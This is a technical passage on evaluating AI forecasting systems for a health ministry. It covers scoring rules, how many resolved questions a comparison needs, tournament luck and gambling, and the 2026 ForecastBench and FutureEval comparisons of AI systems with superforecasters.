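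If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ranking of the systems reverses. System A leads to 333 mistakes, whatever the doctors do about the images rated at 50 per cent, and System B leads to 211. A Brier score averages over all thresholds for acting, so a hospital that knows its own threshold also needs a measure such as the net benefit of acting on the alerts.

### Forecasts of quantities

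A ministry often wants a forecast of a number, such as the peak count of flu beds, with a range around it. The usual score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976. For every possible bed count, it takes the forecast probability that the peak will be at or below that count and squares its difference from the outcome (1 if the peak was at or below the count, 0 if not). Each squared difference is the Brier score for that threshold, and the CRPS is their sum.

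The result is in the same unit as the forecast. The three forecasts below are centred on 1,000 beds, and the last two are normal distributions.

| Forecast | CRPS if the peak is 1,000 | CRPS if the peak is 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,000 | 0 beds | 100 beds |
| Standard deviation of 100 | 23 beds | 60 beds |
| Standard deviation of 300 | 70 beds | 83 beds |

When a forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, so a ministry can use it to compare an adviser that gives ranges with an old spreadsheet that gives only single numbers. The forecast with a standard deviation of 300 scores poorly in both columns because it is too spread out.

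### Skill against a baseline

A skill score expresses the improvement over a baseline as a share of the baseline's score: 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score). The adviser with 100 forecasts has a skill score of 1 − 0.175/0.21, or 17 per cent. The Mayo Clinic's readmission model scored 0.107, against 0.136 for giving everyone the average risk, so its skill score is about 21 per cent. A negative skill score means the ministry would have done better with the baseline.

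In the Polymarket test by Li, Li and Cong, four Claude models had a skill of 11 to 15 per cent on the newer questions, while a small Qwen model was 8 per cent worse than the baseline. These models are now old, and they could not search for information. The baseline was also slightly harder to beat than a live one could be, because the researchers calculated the overall frequency from the outcomes.

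Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Suppose a system estimates a 30 per cent chance of an event for which the baseline is 10 per cent. If the event does not happen, the baseline's Brier score is only 0.01, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. The system would maximise its expected skill on that single question by reporting about 0.5 per cent. The problem fades as the number of independent forecasts grows, provided that the ministry averages the Brier scores before dividing. If it calculated skill for each question and averaged the results, the incentive to misreport would remain however many forecasts there were.

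The name of a score can also mislead. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events, uses "Brier skill score" to mean 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, with 0 for declining to answer. A forecast that gave the Seattle Seahawks a 55 per cent chance of winning the Super Bowl, and two other teams 25 and 10 per cent, would get 0.725 when Seattle won, but this does not mean it was 72.5 per cent better than a baseline. Murphy uses a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which converts a Brier score of 0.25 to 50 and one of 0.16 to 60.

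None of these formulas makes scores from different sets of questions comparable. Hoessly shows this with simulated patients whose true risks are known. A model of osteoporosis, which 7 per cent of the patients had, scored 0.064 even though it overstated every risk by about 10 percentage points. A perfect model of who smokes scored 0.168, because smoking is more common and harder to predict. (Even a perfect model can't score 0 unless every outcome is certain in advance, so a score of 0 on real patients probably means that something has gone wrong.)

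Comparing groups with the same overall frequency of the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. In another pair of Hoessly's simulations, half the patients in each group had the outcome. A model with errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 in the group where risks ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, while a perfect model scored 0.200 in the group where most risks were near 50 per cent. Their skill scores would be 28 and 20 per cent, so the worse model would still rank higher. Evaluators therefore need to compare systems on the same questions or correct for difficulty, as ForecastBench does.

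### The conclave

Calibration on its own can make a useful forecaster look worse than a useless one. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1 per cent chance. Exactly one in 100 is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished likely winners from unlikely ones. Another gives 10 per cent to each of five front-runners and 0.5 per cent to each of the rest, and one of the five wins. This forecaster looks miscalibrated because events given 10 per cent happened 20 per cent of the time, and events given 0.5 per cent never happened.

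The proper scores give the opposite ranking. The forecaster who picked out front-runners has an average Brier score of 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the other, and an average log penalty of 0.032, against 0.056. That forecaster has the better Brier score because, in the decomposition, a separation of 0.0019 outweighs a calibration error of 0.0005.

The miscalibration is probably an accident as well. The five front-runners had a combined chance of 50 per cent, or an average of 10 per cent each. Only one cardinal could win, so the observed frequency among them in a single conclave had to be either 0 or 20 per cent, however good the forecaster was.

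### Rare events and coin flips

An average Brier score can also hide the skill that matters most. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, 50 like coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who gives each question its correct base rate scores 0.25 on the coin flips and 0.0475 on the rare events.

| Forecaster | Coin flips | Rare events | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
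| Knows only the base rates | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Foresees every rare event perfectly | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Has some skill on coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

A government might value perfect warning of rare disasters highly, but the forecaster who provides it ranks second because no one could improve their score by more than 0.0475 on those questions.

The log score narrows the gap between the two forecasters. If the forecaster with some skill gets 0.15 by sorting the coin flips correctly into groups at about 82 and 18 per cent, the average log penalties are 0.338 for that forecaster and 0.347 for the one who foresees the rare events. This near tie still seems wrong for a ministry that worries mainly about disasters. The better remedy is to report the two kinds of question separately. The forecaster who foresees the rare events then has a skill score of 100 per cent on those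 events, the other has 40 per cent on coin flips, and officials can decide which skill they need.

Hoessly discusses a related problem with warnings. If a danger has a true chance of 10 per cent, a system that gives it a probability of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.1125 expected for a system that gives it 25 per cent. Most people would rather have the second system's warning. Under the log score, the first system would risk an infinite penalty, or the maximum penalty if the score is capped.

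### When the ruling is wrong

Proper scores reward forecasters for giving their honest probability of the recorded outcome, which may differ from what happened. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, four of 100 automated rulings were wrong. Suppose that rulings are wrong 4 per cent of the time, whether or not the event happened, and that an event has a true chance of 99 per cent. The record will show a "yes" with probability 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.01 × 0.04, or about 95 per cent. A system would therefore get its best expected score by reporting 95 per cent, under both the Brier score and the log score.

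The temptation to misreport is much stronger under the log score. Reporting the honest 99 per cent raises the expected log penalty by a fifth, from 0.196 to 0.236, but raises the expected Brier score by only 3 per cent.

Paleka and colleagues calculate how far a forecaster should limit its probabilities when some questions are resolved wrongly. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and a share η of the questions is resolved wrongly, the forecaster gets the best log score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that figure. With 4 per cent resolved wrongly, the limits are about 7 and 93 per cent. The gain is only about 0.003 on an average penalty of 0.54, because few of the questions are near-certain. It would be larger in a record full of near-certain events.

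If the record keeper knows how often recorded outcomes are wrong, it can adjust each forecast for those errors before scoring it, a method *Properization* (2018) sets out for measurements with known errors. For a yes-or-no question, the keeper would convert a reported 99 per cent to 95 and score that, so the system would have no reason to make the adjustment itself. Even then, according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), scores from records with different error rates are not comparable without a further correction. Without it, a system whose outcomes people checked by hand would have an advantage over one whose outcomes were judged automatically.

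The ministry should recheck either all the rulings or a random sample, which would also give it an estimate of the error rate. Rechecking only the rulings that contradict a confident forecast would correct the mistakes that lowered the system's score but leave the ones that raised it.

### Which scores to publish

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. For an advisory system, the Brier score is the safer headline, because neither a mistaken ruling nor a typing error can swamp it. The log score should take its place when a confident miss would be the worst failure and the rulings are reliable. Forecasts of quantities need the CRPS. Whichever score leads, the ministry should publish:

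- the average Brier score and log penalty, with the formulas and any cap
- the baseline's scores on the same questions, and the skill calculated from the averages
- a calibration table with the number of forecasts in each row
- separate results for rare events and for each type of decision
- the estimated share of mistaken rulings

The registration should also name the headline score and the groups, so that nobody can pick the most flattering combination afterwards.

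## How many resolved predictions are enough

Suppose the health ministry's adviser ends the year with an average Brier score of 0.17 and a rival system with 0.19. The adviser may be the better forecaster, or it may have been lucky. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows how slowly the effect of luck shrinks as more questions resolve. If every question is a true coin flip, a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off still beats a perfect one about 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions and 2 per cent of the time over 400.

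Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports a simulation that used more varied questions and the log score. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average still beat a perfect one in about 24 per cent of 50-question contests.

### Comparing two systems on the same questions

The ministry should give both systems the same questions and calculate the difference between their scores on each one. On the flu question, say the adviser gives 70 per cent and the rival 55. If the event happens, the adviser scores 0.09 and the rival 0.2025, so the adviser leads by 0.1125. If it doesn't, the adviser scores 0.49 and the rival 0.3025, so the adviser trails by 0.1875. These two results are 0.30 apart, so if they are equally likely, the standard deviation of the score difference is half of that, or 0.15. *Foresight Arena* gives the general formula as twice the gap between the two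 forecasts, times √(q(1 − q)), where q is the true chance of the event.

The number of questions needed to detect a true difference of 0.02 follows in three steps.

- Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n.
- The usual test counts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good systems will differ by that much only 5 per cent of the time.
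- The ministry also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference, which statisticians call the test's power. For 80 per cent power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the bar, or 2.80 in all.

Setting 0.02 equal to 2.80 × 0.15/√n gives n = (2.80 × 0.15/0.02)² = 441 questions. *Foresight Arena* gets 348 because it tests only whether a system beats the market. A ministry that also wants to know whether a system does worse than the market needs 441.

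A difference of 0.02 is fairly large. If one system always gave the true probability, the other would have to be off by about 14 percentage points on every question to score 0.02 worse.

Comparing two systems takes many more predictions when they answer different questions. If each system's squared error has a standard deviation of 0.2, each needs about 1,570 questions. Pairing their scores on shared questions lowers that number because both systems tend to do badly on the same hard questions, and subtracting one score from the other removes the error they have in common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" gain in precision. Li and colleagues used pairing in their Polymarket test, comparing each pair of models only on questions that both had answered.

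Miller also recommends asking a model each question several times and averaging the scores. This works well for exam questions, where much of the noise comes from the model's varying answers. It helps less in forecasting because much of the noise comes from the event, which happens only once, so ten forecasts of the same flu peak still count as one question.

The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption, but the ministry can check it against the two systems' forecasts before any outcome is known. MacKay shows that luck in the outcomes can't make the per-question standard deviation of the score difference larger than the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the forecasts. If that gap is 10 percentage points, the average score difference over 100 questions has a standard error of at most 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. This standard error doesn't include the uncertainty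 about whether the lead would carry over to other kinds of question.

MacKay applied the same reasoning to a World Cup forecasting contest he won at the University of York's mathematics department in 2010. His margin over 64 matches was 0.002, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

### Questions that share a cause

The figure of 441 assumes that the questions are independent. Ten questions about flu beds in ten regions are not, because the same winter affects them all. If the adviser gives higher probabilities than its rival in every region, it will score better than the rival on most of the ten questions in a bad winter and worse on most of them in a mild one.

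If each group has m questions and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the ministry needs 441 × 2.8, or about 1,235 questions.

| Brier difference to detect | Independent questions | Groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
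|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,766 | 4,945 |
| 0.02 | 441 | 1,235 |
| 0.03 | 196 | 549 |
| 0.05 | 71 | 199 |

Adding questions to the same groups soon adds little. With a correlation of 0.2, a group is never worth more than five independent questions (1/0.2), however many it contains. Twenty groups are therefore worth at most 100 independent questions, and the ministry needs at least 89 separate causes to match 441 independent questions.

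Tests of AI systems outside forecasting show how large the effect can be. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a model solve 100 mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of its average score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and a model that gets one right usually gets the others right. The design effect is about 40, so the whole test provides about as much information as 130 independent questions.

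An analyst can correct for this by treating each group as a unit, but the correction needs many groups. Qiu built 95 per cent intervals by resampling whole groups. These intervals contained the true score 85 per cent of the time with ten templates and 53 per cent of the time with coding tasks from two software projects. Estimating the correlation beforehand from separate data worked better.

### Events too rare to count

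Suppose a certain kind of outbreak has a 5 per cent chance each time the ministry asks about it. The adviser correctly says 5 per cent and its rival says 1 per cent. The adviser's expected lead in Brier score is only 0.04², or 0.0016, per question. Detecting that lead takes about 930 independent questions, of which about 47 would end in an outbreak. At 20 questions a year, that is more than 46 years. Using the log score would still require about 600 questions.

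Predictions of catastrophes are even harder to judge. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has about a 90 per cent chance of not happening in ten years. If it doesn't happen, a system that always gave it a probability of zero will have a perfect score, slightly better than that of a system that always gave the correct 1 per cent.

MacKay describes a proper scoring rule for rare events such as earthquakes. The forecaster receives a regular payment, reduced by a fraction equal to the stated probability of an earthquake. If an earthquake happens, the forecaster also loses an amount that grows with the logarithm of one over that probability. This rule gives the forecaster a reason to report small probabilities honestly, but it doesn't solve the problem of having too few earthquakes to judge the forecasts by.

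Pooling predictions about outbreaks, drug shortages and hospital closures in many countries can help the ministry to some extent. If the system gave each of 1,000 events a 5 per cent chance, about 50 should happen. If 150 happened, its small probabilities would clearly be too low in general. But a good pooled result could come entirely from skill at predicting drug shortages. Officials who rely on it for outbreaks have to assume that the skill transfers, which the pooled score can't test. Questions about the early stages of an outbreak, such as whether a virus will spread between households, come up more often, but predicting them well is a different skill from predicting a pandemic.

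### Why gamblers top the table

Shared causes also affect which system ranks first. If a system was asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election. The system could forecast honestly by weighing both possibilities, or gamble by answering as if one candidate would win.

Paleka and colleagues give a simplified version, evaluated here with the Brier score. Candidates A and B are equally likely to win the election. Each of 100 later events has a two-thirds chance of happening if A wins and a one-third chance if B wins, so the honest forecast for each event is 50 per cent.

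| Forecaster | Expected score if A wins | Expected score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes A will win, says 67% | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Honest, says 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The gambler is the worse forecaster on average, but has about a 48 per cent chance of beating the honest one. If one gambler competes against 20 honest forecasters, the gambler comes first almost half the time and the others share the rest. If a second gambler bets on B, one of the two gamblers will nearly always win.

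Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that prizes for the top places reward distorted forecasts even when the questions are unrelated. A more variable score gives a forecaster a better chance of reaching the top three, even if their average score is worse. They simulated a five-question contest in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 others. The perfect forecaster reached the top three 13.5 per cent of the time with honest forecasts and 17.3 per cent of the time when two of the forecasts were distorted. In a simulated contest with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who moved their most uncertain answer to 0 or 100 per cent reached the top five most often. Honest skilled forecasters did so least often, behind even the unskilled ones.

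This matters even if no AI supplier gambles deliberately. If many systems lean different ways and the ministry picks the one with the best record, it will tend to pick one whose overconfident predictions happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and say it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets.

Luck alone can inflate the winner's score in a large tournament. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 tournament with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. If that many bots were equally good, and each one's score on each question varied independently around the field's average with a standard deviation of 0.15, the winner would still lead the average by about 0.023. In simulations, Aldous (2019, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*) found that the winner of a large contest is less likely than people expect to be one of the best forecasters.

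More questions reduce ordinary luck, but 10,000 questions that all depend on one election would still favour a gambler. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the resolution dates have to differ between periods, so that the election is still uncertain in only one of them. In the example above, if each period had its own even contest and its own 100 questions, the gambler's chance of a better overall score would fall from 48 per cent to about 18 per cent with three periods and 6 per cent with ten.

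The ministry can also remove the prize for coming first. Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. MacKay would have contestants submit all their forecasts at the start so that they can't adjust them to the standings. He did this himself in 2010, when he switched to more cautious probabilities with a few matches left to protect his lead. A live adviser can't forecast everything on the first day, but the ministry can keep the standings secret until the end.

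### Showing that two systems are equal

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the combined forecasts of 12 language models with those of 925 people on 31 questions and found no significant difference. If the differences in score on each question had a standard deviation of 0.15, a test of that size would miss a true average gap of 0.05 more than half the time. The models are now old, but people still treat a finding of no significant difference as evidence of equal accuracy when they judge newer ones. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AIA Forecaster's developers did not make this mistake and acknowledged that their 64 live questions were too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

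To show equality, the ministry has to say beforehand how large a difference it would ignore. Suppose it sets this margin at 0.02. An equivalence test then asks whether the data rule out both a lead and a deficit of that size. In practice, the systems pass if the 90 per cent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. (The interval is 90 per cent because the test allows a 5 per cent risk of error on each side.)

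| Independent questions | Measured difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | −0.021 to 0.029 | Undecided |
| 500 | 0.004 | −0.007 to 0.015 | Equal within the margin |
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.014 | A real difference, but within the margin |

If the systems are exactly equal, an 80 per cent chance of passing requires (2.93 × 0.15/0.02)², or about 482, independent questions. If one is truly worse by 0.01, the same chance requires about 1,390, because the interval has to fit into the remaining half of the margin.

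Fixing the margin in advance matters because almost any two systems will count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, with bounds of a "medium" effect size, and labelled it exploratory because it wasn't in their registered plan. A medium effect is conventionally half a standard deviation, which would be 0.075 here. That is larger than the 0.07 gap between a forecaster who scores 0.18 and one who scores 0.25 by always saying 50 per cent.

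### Setting the size and the stopping rule

A supplier that checks the results every month and stops when they look good will often find a difference that doesn't exist. If two systems are equally good and the supplier runs a 5 per cent significance test at ten evenly spaced points, at least one test will be significant about 19 per cent of the time.

The simplest rule is to analyse the record once, on a date fixed beforehand. A ministry that needs to check the record repeatedly can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often someone checks and whenever they stop. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) develops these for comparing forecasters and applies them to the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 baseball games. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size, so a close comparison will take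 longer.

Before the first forecast, the ministry should:

1. Choose the smallest Brier difference that would change its decision, and the margin within which it would treat two systems as equal.
2. Estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences, and their correlation within groups, from earlier questions that won't count towards the result.
3. Calculate the number of independent questions and multiply it by the design effect.
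4. Add an allowance for void questions. If 8 per cent are void, as has been usual at Metaculus, 1,235 scored questions require about 1,340 registered ones.
5. Limit the number of questions that depend on any one cause, and spread the forecasts over several periods.
6. Register either a single date for the analysis or a confidence sequence. Any early look should include only questions whose full period has ended, because a "yes" can often arrive before a "no".
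7. If the total is out of reach, publish the smallest difference that the record can detect. With 200 independent questions, that is about 0.03.

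## What the live forecasting benchmarks show

A ministry that has not yet collected hundreds of resolved forecasts can look at other people's records. Since 2024, two public projects, ForecastBench and Metaculus' FutureEval, have asked AI systems questions about the future and compared their answers with those of skilled human forecasters.

### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), has 250 "market questions" and 250 "dataset questions". The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. One was whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026. Software generates the dataset questions from public data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence.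 Bastani and colleagues give the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days to late December 2025 than in an average month of the previous year.

FRI compiles the questions ten days before the forecasts are due. Developers can enter any system on the main leaderboard, called the tournament, including systems that search the web or combine several models. The prompt for each market question includes the market's price on the day FRI compiled the question. (If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of 36 per cent.) A second leaderboard is for plain models that get neither tools nor market prices.

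New entrants wait 50 days before they appear on the tournament leaderboard, so that enough questions can resolve. FRI gives market and dataset questions equal weight and reports the result as a Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, first described this index as strictly proper, which FRI's researchers then corrected. On a single question, a forecaster would do best by answering 0 or 100 per cent instead of their actual estimate, but with ten independent questions the best answer is already close to that estimate.

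FRI's human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters who answered a set of questions once, in July 2024. They also saw market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's published data, quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### How FutureEval works

FutureEval tests people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus released a new question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer each. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Nearly a third required a numerical answer, and some were multiple choice. All resolved within a few months.

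Ten "Pro Forecasters", whom Metaculus chooses for their records on its platform, answered a random sample of about a third of the questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

The main comparison is between a team of bots and a team of ten Pros. Metaculus ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros don't answer, picks the top ten, and takes the median of their forecasts (or an average, for numeric questions). It combines the Pros' forecasts the same way. Because Metaculus picks the bots on one set of questions and scores them on another, the bot team's score isn't inflated the way the winner's score in a large contest is.

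The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

### The gap on FutureEval

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
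| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.3% lower |

The last column converts the scores into probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, when the Pros gave a 50 per cent chance to an event that later happened, the bots typically gave it about 41 per cent. By the following spring, the bots would have given such an event more than 49 per cent.

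The summer result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), has a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 93.5 per cent chance that the teams are equal, and showing that they are would take an equivalence test. The summer interval in the table, calculated from the p-value, is wider than the spring one, so the spring season is better evidence that the teams are close, even though its score was further from zero.

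A select group of bots nearly tied the Pros, but a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 against them, about the same as the best bots in 2024. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

Some of the rules also help the bots. Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's stated range, so a bot's worst answers never count against it. The website also stops people from entering such forecasts, but a hospital's AI system may have no similar check.

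### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

When ForecastBench began, expert forecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001), as Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported in *ForecastBench*. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues put GPT-4.5's adjusted Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. By the following March, the projected date had moved back to 2027.

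In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably already caught up with the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a deficit as large as the one FRI measured would occur by chance 41 per cent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

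Another 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Rankings there can change quickly. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters in March, but only one was still ahead in April.

FRI cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that the statistical method linking them to today's questions grows less reliable with time, and that the results could change as more questions resolve. It also said that the data were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published any results from it by early December.

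### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The company says that AI has not equalled its forecasters in its client work, but it publishes no figures and concedes that the sample is small. Its objections to the benchmark are easier to check.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters of 2024 faced many questions in little time, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It estimates that about eight people answered each question, while even its smallest commissions use at least 16, who discuss the evidence and revise their forecasts. AI may therefore have caught up with a weakened version of superforecasting. A reader of Bastani and colleagues complained instead that the comparison was unfair to AI, because FRI set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually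 more accurate than its members. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself a small crowd.

FutureEval avoids most of these problems because its Pros worked in 2026, conferred, and answered the same questions as the bots. When Good Judgment wrote its reply, it could still cite Metaculus' report that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin". In September, Metaculus published the spring result, in which the margin had almost disappeared. The Pros aren't Good Judgment's own teams, but the result makes it less likely that the conditions in 2024 fully explain AI's apparent catch-up.

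Another objection concerns the questions. FRI gives more weight to Cassi's lead on market questions because those questions often call for judgement about one-off events. But Good Judgment points out that the market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which a system could answer largely from statistics. Developers also know which data series the dataset questions come from and can tune their systems to those series. Both points are fair reasons to doubt what the scores mean for decision-makers, but they don't show that the scores are wrong.

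In a survey that FRI published in February 2026, superforecasters' median prediction was that AI would pass the benchmark by 2028. But one respondent warned that with so many systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass by chance, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues had themselves reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did as well as the market and cited market trackers in its explanations. In September 2025 superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100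 per cent when market prices implied a figure in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve cut rates. This is weak evidence for a ranking, because moving from 92 to 100 per cent improves a Brier score by only 0.0064 when the forecast is right, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight such decisions a year.

### How the difficulty adjustment works

ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions by measuring each against the market on the same questions, which helps show how much the leading systems add to the market price. Suppose one forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.03 on questions where the market scored 0.02, and another averages 0.18 where the market scored 0.20. The first has the better raw score but did 0.01 worse than the market, while the second beat the market by 0.02 on harder questions.

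For market questions, FRI therefore subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The dataset questions have no market, so FRI estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using the scores of forecasters who answered overlapping sets of questions. In FRI's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

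Here is the calculation for the superforecasters' market questions, 57 of which had resolved by August 2026.

- Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.
- FRI adds the market's average Brier score over all the market questions in the benchmark, which was 0.0769 on 11 August. This gives 0.0596.
- The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, so their Brier Index is 100 × (1 − 0.244), or 75.6.

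The figure added in the second step is the same for everyone on a given day, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But it changes as questions resolve, and between April and August 2026 it rose by 37 per cent. The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market stayed the same. The added figure also affects percentage comparisons. In April Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50 per cent larger than the superforecasters'. With August's figure, the same difference would have been about 33 per cent.

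The adjustment also assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2024 as in 2026. If they have become more accurate since then, perhaps because AI systems now trade, beating them by 0.0173 is harder than it was, and the comparison unduly favors the superforecasters. The bias is in the AI's favor if prices have become less accurate.

Dominus found that most forecasters do best against the market when the price is near 50 per cent, contrary to a related assumption that their lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. This could have distorted the comparison with humans, but correcting for the mix of questions raised the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

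### What copying the price would earn

The adjustment measures every entrant against the market, so it also gives the score of an entrant who adds nothing to the market price. The prompt displays the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, while FRI measures difficulty with the price from the due date. On 3,175 questions for which Dominus had both prices, the displayed price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer price 0.0767.

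An entrant who submitted the displayed price every time would therefore have an adjusted score of about +0.0076. Adding 0.0769 gives 0.0845, whose square root is 0.2907, so the Brier Index would be 70.93. Submitting the newer price would give a Brier Index of 72.26, but the entrant would have to look that price up.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
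| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Price displayed in the prompt | 70.93 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows are medians from an experiment in which FRI ran its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Seeing the price improved the models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored even better on average by submitting that price unchanged.

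Most other entrants also failed to beat the market. Dominus collected 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions and tested the 527 entrants that had answered at least 50 of them. For each entrant, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples from its questions to test whether luck could explain its lead or deficit against the market. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 entrants had done significantly worse than the market and none significantly better.

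The correction matters because about 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them had a real advantage, about 2.5 per cent, or about two entrants, would pass an ordinary test by luck. The two that passed were Cassi's system, which led the market by 0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, who led by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). To pass the corrected test on its own, an entrant would have needed a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001.

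Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should get the easier test because other people had named them before the reanalysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its human standard before it had any scores, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which FRI had named because it already topped the same leaderboard.

Dominus's description of the scoring agrees with FRI's. Bastani and colleagues say they estimate the difficulty of market questions from the market's Brier scores, and the formula reproduces the published 75.6. But Dominus's claim that the 442 entrants did worse than the price they were shown doesn't follow from this method. The test uses FRI's adjusted scores, so it compares the entrants with the newer price. A perfect copy of the displayed price would fall short of the newer one by 0.0076, and with enough questions the test would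 count that copy as having done worse than the price it was shown.

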